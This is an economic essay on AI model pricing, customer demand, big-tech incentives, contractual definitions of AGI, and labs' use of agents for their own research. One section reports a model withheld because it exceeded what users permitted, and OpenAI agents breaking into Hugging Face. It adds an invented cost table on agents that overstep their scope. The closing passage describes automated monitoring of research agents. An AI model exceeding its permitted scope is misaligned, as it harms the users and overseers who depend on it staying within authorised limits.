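Prices per token can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Willison notes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same list prices, but the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost less than half as much per task for the same programming score. OpenAI had trained Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens.

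Estimates of what a customer saved by moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 differ for the same reason. The price of stored input fell by 75 per cent, from which Woolf inferred a total saving of 70 to 75 per cent for coding agents. But stored input makes up nearly all of an agent's tokens and much less of its bill, so the saving in the invented task above is only 44 per cent. Anthropic claims about 25 per cent for typical work. On Artificial Analysis's general test, the cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.69 because the new model reasoned at greater length, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026).

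Longer-term estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests was falling by a factor of five to ten a year. It attributed a factor of about three to better methods and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and level of performance. Investors can't derive a single rate from these estimates, but even the slowest would make an expensive ability cheap within a few years.

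Some of the recent cuts probably reflect competition more than lower costs. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent in July. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credited efficiency gains, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also pointed to pressure from cheap Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI did not cut the price of Sol, the most powerful version, in July, which suggests that it had more freedom over prices where it had fewer close competitors. That freedom was brief, since OpenAI cut Sol's price by about 20 per cent three weeks later.

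### Which models customers use

Customers send most of their work to cheap models but spend most of their money on expensive ones. The best figures come from companies that route requests from software to many models, such as Vercel and OpenRouter. Vercel's figures for August and September appear in TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and OpenRouter's head of insights wrote OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*.

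| Group of models | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, among OpenAI models on Vercel | 27% | 71% |
| Open-weight models on Vercel | 56% | 14% |
| Open-weight models on OpenRouter | about 60% | 26% |

On these figures, Vercel's customers paid six to seven times as much per token for OpenAI's top two models as for its others. They also switched quickly when a cheaper model was good enough. After Opus 5 appeared at half the price of Fable 5, nine out of ten teams using Fable 5 cut back on it, and Fable 5's share of all spending fell from 13.2 to 4.9 per cent in a month. Yet Astra, at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, took a third of spending on OpenAI models within two days of becoming available on Vercel.

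These customers are mostly software developers using a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are not typical. A hospital with an annual contract will switch less often. The figures also exclude everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The kind of work seems to explain much of the division. On OpenRouter, sorting documents, extracting data and the smaller steps of coding have largely moved to cheap models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026), Anthropic's comparatively expensive models took 70 to 80 per cent of May spending on building apps, coding agents and back-office agents, where a mistake can be costly. Tunguz calculated in *model release exhaustion* that the six most popular models for everyday use on OpenRouter delivered about 77 per cent of the best models' performance at 2.5 per cent of Fable 5's price. That is excellent value for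 a capped task, but a customer in a contest could lose everything because of the missing 23 per cent.

Lower prices have so far increased total spending. Between January 2025 and late September 2026, OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from about half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion, while the average price fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million tokens. These figures imply that weekly spending rose from roughly $385,000 to $23 million. Some of this growth came from new customers joining OpenRouter.

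Eric Glyman, who runs the corporate-card company Ramp, thinks this pattern has ended. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), he said that over the previous two months, businesses had not bought enough extra AI to make up for lower prices. He explained, in effect, that many tasks are capped, perhaps including accounting. Ramp is happy to let its coding agent take 10 per cent longer for half the price. Two months is a short period, and Glyman acknowledged that new models might reverse the change. He also said that 1 per cent of companies account for 80 per cent of spending on tokens, so a few large customers could have caused the whole change.

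If Glyman is right, developers will find it harder to recover the cost of their largest models from ordinary office work. They would still have a reason to train these models, because they can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one (*distillation*). Sales of the smaller, cheaper model may then recover part of the large model's cost, even if few customers pay for the large one directly.

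## What large technology firms and AI laboratories want

The largest technology firms can recover the cost of a model through their other businesses. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. They can recoup their spending on a frontier model by selling more advertisements or renting out more computers, even if few customers pay for the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business, so they rely on investors, subscriptions and sales to other companies.

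### What the firms earn and spend

The table gives unaudited figures for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars. Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets, which for these firms are now mostly data centres and the computers in them. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending.

| | Revenue | Of which | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
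| Alphabet (owner of Google) | 127.6 | Advertising 82.0, cloud 30.7 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 92.3 | Azure cloud 33.2 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 64.6 | Nearly all advertising | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Meta's figures come from the results it published in October (Meta, 2026). Alphabet's come from Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) and, for advertising, from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli news report that also covers Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX*, by the technology analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026), gives Alphabet's capital spending and puts Amazon's at $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, AWS.

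The four companies spent over $210 billion in three months, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their combined plans for 2026 at between $720 billion and $740 billion. He says Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late with data-centre capacity, but *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, says Microsoft left its plan unchanged. The spending now takes most of the cash these businesses produce. Their combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62 billion, down 70 per cent from a year earlier.

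### How each kind of income shapes the product

An advertising business earns more when people stay longer and when each advertisement is more likely to lead to a sale. Meta (2026) reported, in its unaudited annual results, that advertising brought in $196.2 billion of its $201.0 billion in revenue in 2025. If AI raised that advertising revenue by 1 per cent, Meta would gain about $2 billion a year, which would pay for a great deal of model training.

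In the latest quarter, Meta showed 10 per cent more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14 per cent more for each. Together these increases amount to growth of about 25 per cent, nearly all of the 26 per cent rise in revenue, while the number of people using Meta's apps each day grew only 3 per cent. According to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, Meta says AI contributed to an 8.3 per cent increase in clicks on Facebook advertisements and a 15.7 per cent increase in *conversions*, the purchases and other actions that advertisers want. Meta chose which figures to announce, and prices also rise when advertisers have more to spend. Still, a system that picks advertisements for 3.64 billion people a day is already superhuman in one narrow field, and it doesn't need a personality to do this work.

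A company that earns money from attention also has a reason to build an assistant that people talk to for longer than they need to, though this can later prove expensive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to about $18.59 billion to settle claims by American attorneys general over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health.

Advertising can even make a better answer less profitable. Google's AI Mode answers questions directly, so users have less reason to click on anything else. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in October that the company was seeing "lower monetisation" of searches in AI Mode. Search revenue still grew by 12 per cent, and new kinds of advertisement often earn little at first.

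Google hopes to earn more from agents that buy things for their users and take a cut of each sale. A user shopping for a kettle wants the cheapest good one, but shops want to influence the agent's choice, and the company that runs the agent may earn more by letting them. A fairly good agent that sellers can pay to influence could therefore make more money than one that bargains brilliantly for its user.

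Cloud providers have a different incentive, because they earn money from whatever their customers run. Amazon has little reason to care whether a customer wants one brilliant system or fifty thousand mediocre ones, as long as its computers stay busy. Agents suit cloud providers very well because they use a lot of computing power and run overnight. Free models suit them too, because customers still need somewhere to run them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary storage and networking.

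A subscription has almost the opposite effect. Suppose every subscriber pays $20 a month, and computing costs the developer $4 for a light user and $35 for a heavy user. The developer makes $16 on the light user and loses $15 on the heavy one, so it wants people to find the product useful enough to renew but not to use it all day. A fixed fee also favours breadth, because a student, a cook and a shopkeeper all pay the same amount for different kinds of help. Few of them would notice if the model could prove a new theorem.

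Running costs matter a great deal in a consumer product such as Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in August. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts, and about a quarter of them use it on any given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), an Associated Press report. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that Muse needs a great deal of computing power. Meta expects that Muse's cost efficiency must improve more than tenfold before the product can make a profit, and hopes to achieve this within a year. Muse helps with schedules and shopping, so a tenfold fall in its cost is probably worth more to Meta than a large gain in intelligence.

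Companies that buy AI for their own operations mostly want finished work. The developer's financial incentive to deliver it depends on the terms of sale. A developer paid by the token earns as much from a failed attempt as from a successful one, at least until the customer leaves, while a developer paid only for results bears the cost of failure. In a hypothetical example, an agent costs its developer 50 cents per attempt and brings in $2 for each case it settles. Increasing its success rate by a third, from 60 to 80 per cent, would raise the average profit per attempt by more than half, from 70 cents to $1.10.

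### The fear of being displaced

These incentives don't fully explain why Google would add AI Mode to a search engine that earns more without it. The most likely reason is that its users could otherwise go to ChatGPT.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search with ordinary links earns 10 cents and an AI answer earns 6 cents. A company with no rivals would keep the links. But if keeping them would drive half its users to a rival's chatbot, the links would earn only 5 cents for each search it used to handle, so the company would do better by switching. It should switch whenever it expects to lose more than 40 per cent of its users by keeping the links. The investment may be worth making even though revenue falls, because revenue would fall further without it. The same reasoning also explains how every company in an industry can spend heavily and end up no better off, as when two equal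 rivals both upgrade.

From the beginning, large technology firms invested in AI partly to protect their position against rivals. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory with no product and no revenue, for a reported $650 million in 2014. DeepMind's victories at Go and video games then made Google look like the leader in every kind of AI, which helped it to hire researchers and perhaps to sell cloud services. According to *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I* (Kahn, 2020), Satya Nadella of Microsoft had to respond, and his company's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 was partly an admission that its own laboratories had fallen behind. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Kahn that the race was about "enhancing the perception of being a technology leader", in which case it hardly mattered whether general AI ever arrived.

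Investors find defensive spending hard to judge, because nobody can observe the losses it prevents. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had doubled and its search revenue had grown. One analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence thought Google's old profits would return once it was back among the leaders in AI models. If shareholders generally believe this, they will punish a company both for falling behind and for spending to catch up.

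### What the firms say they are building

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by its ability and usefulness, not its resemblance to humans. The definition is also loose, because it doesn't specify whether the humans are average workers or the best ones, or whether "most" means most kinds of work or most of what people earn from it. A system that was slightly better than an ordinary employee at a thousand office jobs could meet the definition without ever having discovered anything.

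Keep the Future Human, an essay against building general AI, takes the definition as evidence of what the companies want. It argues that ordinary AI can already make people more productive, and that the special attraction of general AI is that it can replace workers "one-for-one". The essay is right that this would be a huge market. It also claims that customers won't pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but some employers already spend that much on coding agents, and most of them have kept their programmers. Replacement also seems unlikely to be the main motive at Meta, whose income depends on people having time to look at their phones.

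In a public letter in July 2025, Zuckerberg described what he calls "personal superintelligence", an AI that knows each user well and helps with that person's own goals. He contrasted it with plans by others in the industry to use superintelligence to automate all valuable work. He also expected people to spend less time in office software and more time creating things and connecting with one another. That shift would suit Meta, which sells hardly any office software. By "superintelligence" he seems to mean a very good assistant for everyone. So far that assistant is Muse, though Meta released what it calls its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in the same quarter.

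Microsoft says it wants "humanist superintelligence", a phrase Suleyman introduced in November 2025 when he announced a team to build it. He described systems that solve particular problems, such as diagnosing illness, within firm limits on what they may do by themselves. Such systems are closer to narrow superhuman AI than to superintelligence as Tyler and Bostrom defined it. The plan also fits Suleyman's opposition to machines that seem conscious. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Microsoft was offering its own frontier models in competition with OpenAI's.

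Google DeepMind's old slogan was "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", and its founder, Demis Hassabis, has long put scientific discovery first. He defines general AI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, so he uses the human mind as the standard more directly than OpenAI does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI. In a 2024 essay he described "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and that its owner can run as millions of copies. His target is therefore superhuman in ability, though each copy is on the scale of a single person. Anthropic says its purpose is to see the world safely through the arrival of such systems.

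Chinese companies describe their goals in similar terms. Eddie Wu of Alibaba told investors in February 2025 that general AI was the company's first objective, and noted that wages make up about half of the world's output. That September, he called general AI only the starting point and superintelligence the goal. Alibaba also gives away many of its Qwen models, which suits its cloud business. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he pursues general AI out of curiosity and is in no hurry to make money. His hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so the company did not need to make money quickly.

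### General-AI projects before the boom

Similar aims were common before the large sums arrived. In 2017 and again in 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, tried to list every active project to build general AI. Its researchers used only public information. They searched the field's main journal and conference proceedings, the web, the business database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and asked readers of the first survey for suggestions. For each project they recorded the institution, country, size, stated goals, attention to safety, any military links and whether it published its code.

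The 2017 survey found 45 projects in 30 countries, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from a better search. When the researchers applied what they had learned to 2017, they found that 70 projects had been active then. Thirteen of these had stopped by 2020, and fifteen others had appeared.

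Companies ran about half of the general AI projects in 2020, and universities ran the next largest share. More than half of all the projects claimed humanitarian goals. The next most common goal was the pursuit of knowledge, mainly at universities, some of which had funding from military research agencies. Only nine projects had any identifiable military connection, mostly for basic research, and no government was running a large project. Many of the companies hoped to sell general AI as a product, but few gave profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that the real goals might differ from the published ones. They also excluded a large group of projects that announced a focus on general AI but showed no other sign of working on it.

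Two of the four largest projects in 2020, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts to simulate brains, and both have ended. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. The survey lists OpenAI as a non-profit, but it is now a company, and Microsoft's share of it was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. DeepMind's administrative expenses, which included staff and computing, were $746 million in 2018. Alphabet's capital spending in a single quarter is now almost 70 times as much, though it covers far more than DeepMind's research. Examining corporate control was the right choice, since the small independent projects that made up most of the survey's list have played little part in the field since.

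### How a contract defined general AI

OpenAI and Microsoft once had to define general AI because a great deal of money depended on the definition. Drawing on OpenAI's announcements, Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI agreed in 2019 to license only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. General AI would belong to OpenAI's non-profit parent, so Microsoft's commercial rights would end if the research it was paying for succeeded.

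The charter's definition was too vague for this purpose, since people could argue for years over whether a machine outperforms humans at "most" work. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement used a profit threshold instead. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved general AI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

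This was a very odd test of intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI sold a competent bookkeeping agent to 10 million businesses and made $1,000 a year from each. It would earn $100 billion in ten years and could pass the test with a product that no one would call superhuman. A system that made great scientific discoveries but earned little from them would fail. The test was reasonable as a contract term, though, because accountants could apply it and it protected Microsoft from losing its rights before earning a return.

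The two companies replaced the arrangement in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and changed it again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | To 2032, including models built after general AI; exclusive until general AI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Until experts verify general AI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
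| Where OpenAI can sell access for software developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until general AI, with exceptions | On any cloud |

Under the 2025 terms, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built general AI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft could now pursue general AI by itself or with others, which the earlier agreement had forbidden. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before the declaration, it had to stay within limits on computing power. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

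Microsoft would no longer have lost the models after a declaration of AGI, but OpenAI would still have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Press reports put that share at 20 per cent, which neither company has confirmed. At that rate OpenAI would save $2 billion on every $10 billion it earned, giving it a strong reason to declare early and Microsoft an equally strong reason to want a sceptical panel. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised the companies for publishing no definition, criteria or names.

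The panel may never have to meet. Since April, OpenAI's payments have continued "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and The Verge both took to mean that the clause on general AI no longer applied. The companies haven't said so, and as recently as February they had said that the definition and process were unchanged. But the agreement now relies on dates and a cap on payments where it used to rely on the definition.

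Microsoft makes money from OpenAI whether or not OpenAI reaches its goal, and even if its models disappoint. Between July and September 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in cloud fees and revenue sharing, almost 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis that attributes about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. With that much revenue at stake, Microsoft needs OpenAI to stay in business and use a lot of computing power.

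### A capable model that OpenAI didn't sell

The products a company refuses to sell are also evidence of what its customers want. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what its user had permitted it to do. OpenAI had sold GPT-6 Astra with its hacking features restricted, but it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra entirely while continuing to sell the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

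An invented example shows why such a model is hard to sell, even to a buyer who cares only about money. A company can choose between two agents to manage its accounts:

| | Abler agent | More obedient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per task | $50 | $40 |
| Exceeds its scope | Once in 1,000 tasks | Once in 10,000 tasks |
| Average damage each time | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected damage per task | $30 | $3 |
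| Net benefit per task | $20 | $37 |

The more capable agent is the better choice only if it exceeds its scope less than about once in 2,300 tasks. Even this example favors it, because a more capable agent can probably do more damage when it oversteps. The company could have a person approve every action, but that would use up much of the saving. Buyers seldom know these probabilities in advance, so they are likely to judge a model by its worst published incident, which would also hurt its developer's other sales.

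Stross predicted that nobody would pay for a machine with motives of its own, and this case is the closest thing to a market test of his claim. Tests like OpenAI's show only that a model does things nobody authorised, not that it has motives, though the result is much the same for the customer. But the case doesn't support the stronger claim that nobody will pay for great ability, because OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November, at a lower price than GPT-6 Astra.

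OpenAI surely had concerns besides lost sales. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another incident could have led to lawsuits or new laws. OpenAI may also have thought the release would be wrong. All of these reasons favour models that do what their users ask and then stop, with more intelligence only if the developer can keep it under control.

### A real aim or a way to raise money

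Sceptics have long suspected that talk of general AI is aimed at investors. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Kahn in 2020 that OpenAI used "aggressive press manipulation" to raise money and had to maintain the illusion that something historic was happening. Other critics pointed to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld in 2019 as too easy to misuse and released nine months later. OpenAI denied manipulating anyone and asked people to judge it by its work. Much of that work has since proved important, which weakens Lipton's charge, although a company can exaggerate and later succeed.

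Fitzgerald counts how often companies say "superintelligence" when they present their results, and in October neither Amazon nor Google used the word. Amazon can justify spending $220 billion this year by pointing to customers who are waiting to rent its computers. Meta has no comparable cloud business, so it has to describe a future product to explain spending $135 billion or more. Zuckerberg put "personal superintelligence for everyone" at the top of the same announcement in which Meta created a new class of shares to help it raise capital. This pattern fits the view that the word is a substitute for present revenue. However, it rests on very few companies, and DeepMind is no less ambitious because Google's managers don't mention its ambitions in a financial presentation.

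There is better evidence that the aim is real. OpenAI and DeepMind both chose it years before they had anything to sell. Anthropic spends more on computing for its own research and training than for its customers, which a company that only wanted to look ambitious would be unlikely to do. But a developer that earns almost all its revenue from recent models has to keep training new ones to survive. We would expect heavy research spending both from a sincere believer in superintelligence and from an ordinary firm with fast competitors, and the laboratories' growing use of AI to do that research also fits both.

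OpenAI's decision to give up the clause on general AI is more informative, because the clause was worth something only if general AI came soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI expected to pay Microsoft another $40 billion by 2030, and saw a 25 per cent chance that experts would verify general AI in time to cancel half of it. The clause would then be worth $5 billion to OpenAI, and a cap on payments that saved more than that would be a better deal, even before counting the freedom to sell on other clouds. The more confident OpenAI was that it would soon convince a panel of experts, the more it would have demanded in return for the clause. The trade therefore suggests that OpenAI had some doubt about the date, or perhaps about the panel, but it may still have been trying to build general AI.

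A leader can both believe in superintelligence and find it useful for raising money. What gets built depends on who can overrule that leader. Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025 that Meta was "aggressively front-loading" its computing capacity in case superintelligence came early, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates* (2025). Meta's new shares carry no votes, so the company can sell them to raise money for AI without weakening his control. Shareholders who think he is wrong can sell their shares, which may lower the price, but they can't make him build something else.

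## AI research as the laboratories' own use for AI

Even without customer demand, a laboratory may build a machine for its own use, above all for AI research. Suppose the machine finds a way to train models with 20 per cent less computing power. If the computing for the next training run would have cost $1 billion, the laboratory saves $200 million. It can use the same method for every later model without paying for the discovery again.

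Laboratories spend enough on computing to make using AI for their own research attractive. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so getting the same results with a tenth less computing would have saved it nearly $600 million. Speed may matter even more, because a laboratory that earns over 80 per cent of its revenue from models no more than six months old can lose most of its sales if it falls a few months behind.

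A laboratory also pays less than its customers do to use its models for research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research staff was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. OpenAI itself pays only the cost of running the models, though it also gives up sales when computing capacity is short.

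Tyler wanted researchers to work directly on machines that design machines, but he thought such tools would be very hard to sell. A laboratory that uses such a tool itself doesn't have to sell it, and may prefer not to. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model can do in frontier AI research. Safety may be the only reason, but the limit also makes it harder for rivals to use the model to catch up.

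The laboratories are open about wanting automated research. OpenAI says it "can bring down the cost of advanced intelligence" and may help to make AI safer. The Information described an automated AI researcher as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that several companies are pursuing *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves itself with little or no human help. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that slowing down would probably be good for the world if everyone could slow down together. They feared that companies would secretly break such an agreement, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

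A research agent can be useful without being superhuman. But because AI research involves both discovery and competition, extra ability is still valuable above the human level, whereas in claims processing it would not be.

### From an idea to the next model

The research loop starts with an idea, such as a change to the training data or model design. Agents easily produce plausible ideas, so the hard part is choosing among them. Anthropic tested how well its Claude models choose, using 129 moments from its researchers' work just before the researcher took a wrong turn. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. In November 2025 the best model beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and by April 2026 a newer one did so 64 per cent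 of the time. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researchers went wrong. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that the models are improving than that they have better judgement than the researchers.

Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that line counts almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Engineers can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews code too, and Anthropic estimates that its reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website.

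The code then goes into experiments, and agents are very good at some of these. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The agent can time every version it tries, which gives it a reward it can check without anyone's opinion.

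Experiments on large models also need a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If agents propose ten times as many experiments, those experiments must still share the same processors. OpenAI had plenty of other work waiting for its processors when it restricted research on its Astra models in August 2026 because of their possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra in one type of training fell by 59 per cent, but researchers found other uses for about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

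Researchers must then decide whether a result is real and whether it will hold for a full-sized model. In one Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weaker model's performance and the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

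The last step is to train the next model, which is then used in the research. Here too, a shortage of hardware may slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Some of the best methods may therefore look unimpressive in small experiments, and a laboratory may need more processors before it can use them.

Speeding up one step of this loop soon brings diminishing returns. Suppose a hypothetical project takes 100 days: 10 to choose an idea, 40 to write code, 30 to wait for experiments and 20 to judge the results. Agents that write code ten times faster would cut the total to 64 days. Even if they did everything except the experiments instantly, the project would still take 30 days.

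### Is research where the money is?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the laboratories overrate research as a use for AI. They argued this in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, and have since co-founded Mechanize, a company based on that view.

Erdil and Barnett's first piece of evidence is American productivity growth. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Official statistics attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to research paid for by companies, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about the same amount. Research therefore explains only about 20 per cent of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. Erdil and Barnett add that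 the country spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on researchers. A company also captures little of the benefit of its own research, which gives it less reason to buy AI for research.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that a researcher's job needs a wide range of abilities. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks on an official list for medical scientists could be done by reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The other eight tasks involve handling toxic materials, operating equipment, or planning long studies. Any AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, which are a much larger market. They therefore expect AI to automate a lot of ordinary work before it replaces researchers. They advise the laboratories that agents that can browse the web and use office software will earn more than models that can reason like a Nobel prizewinner.

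Critics replied that AI research is easier to automate than most research. It needs no physical experiments, an agent can learn by trial and error, and few laws require a person to do the work. The laboratories know this job better than any other and have years of their own records to train on. Their researchers are very well paid, so even an agent that is expensive to run can pay for itself in AI research before it does in other jobs. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea makes up for many bad ones.

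Another objection was that past growth reflects the limits of human scientists, who take decades to train and can keep only a few things in mind at once. This is a good reason not to treat 20 per cent as a forecast, though it doesn't supply a better figure. Another critic complained that the essay measures only market value, when a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it earned. One of the essay's co-authors replied that he wasn't belittling technological progress. He argued that it also needs infrastructure, tools and many other kinds of labour, so automating researchers alone would raise output much less than automating work in general.

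The 20 per cent figure matters less to this dispute than it seems to, because it estimates what research has been worth to a country rather than to a laboratory. All of a laboratory's products are models, and its own research improves every one of them. It can sell agents to accountants and use research agents to improve the accounting agents, so it doesn't have to choose between the two markets. The point about captured benefits is stronger, because AI prices have fallen so fast that customers soon receive much of the gain. But a laboratory that can keep a method secret for six months may still profit greatly from it.

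If only a very general AI can replace an AI researcher, then a laboratory that builds one can also sell it to almost every employer. But a laboratory can benefit long before that, because an agent that does half of a researcher's tasks saves time and may improve the next model.

### How much research agents do

The most detailed measurement so far is Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

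Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at 1 per cent in March, so almost all of the rise happened in about five months. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal messages and work records for July, which it sorted into 542 categories at several degrees of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Anthropic is therefore using Claude to judge Claude's work. The sharp rise may also exaggerate the change. If Claude already did large parts of most tasks, a modest improvement could have moved many of them from level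 3 to level 4 at about the same time. The index also measures how the work gets done, not how much sooner the next model arrives.

OpenAI uses human job titles to describe its progress. In October 2025 it said it aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system is also meant to work under human supervision.

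OpenAI's agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of its human research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Other figures in OpenAI's post support this reading. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. But the agents do seem to have replaced some of the help that colleagues gave each other. Attendance has fallen at sessions that teams held to help colleagues with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them.

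For now, AI research inside the laboratories looks like the work of a large staff of human-sized agents. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 of them running at any one time on its main internal platform. People set the agents' goals, but most of the supervision is automatic. Software checks each action before the agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system flags around 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

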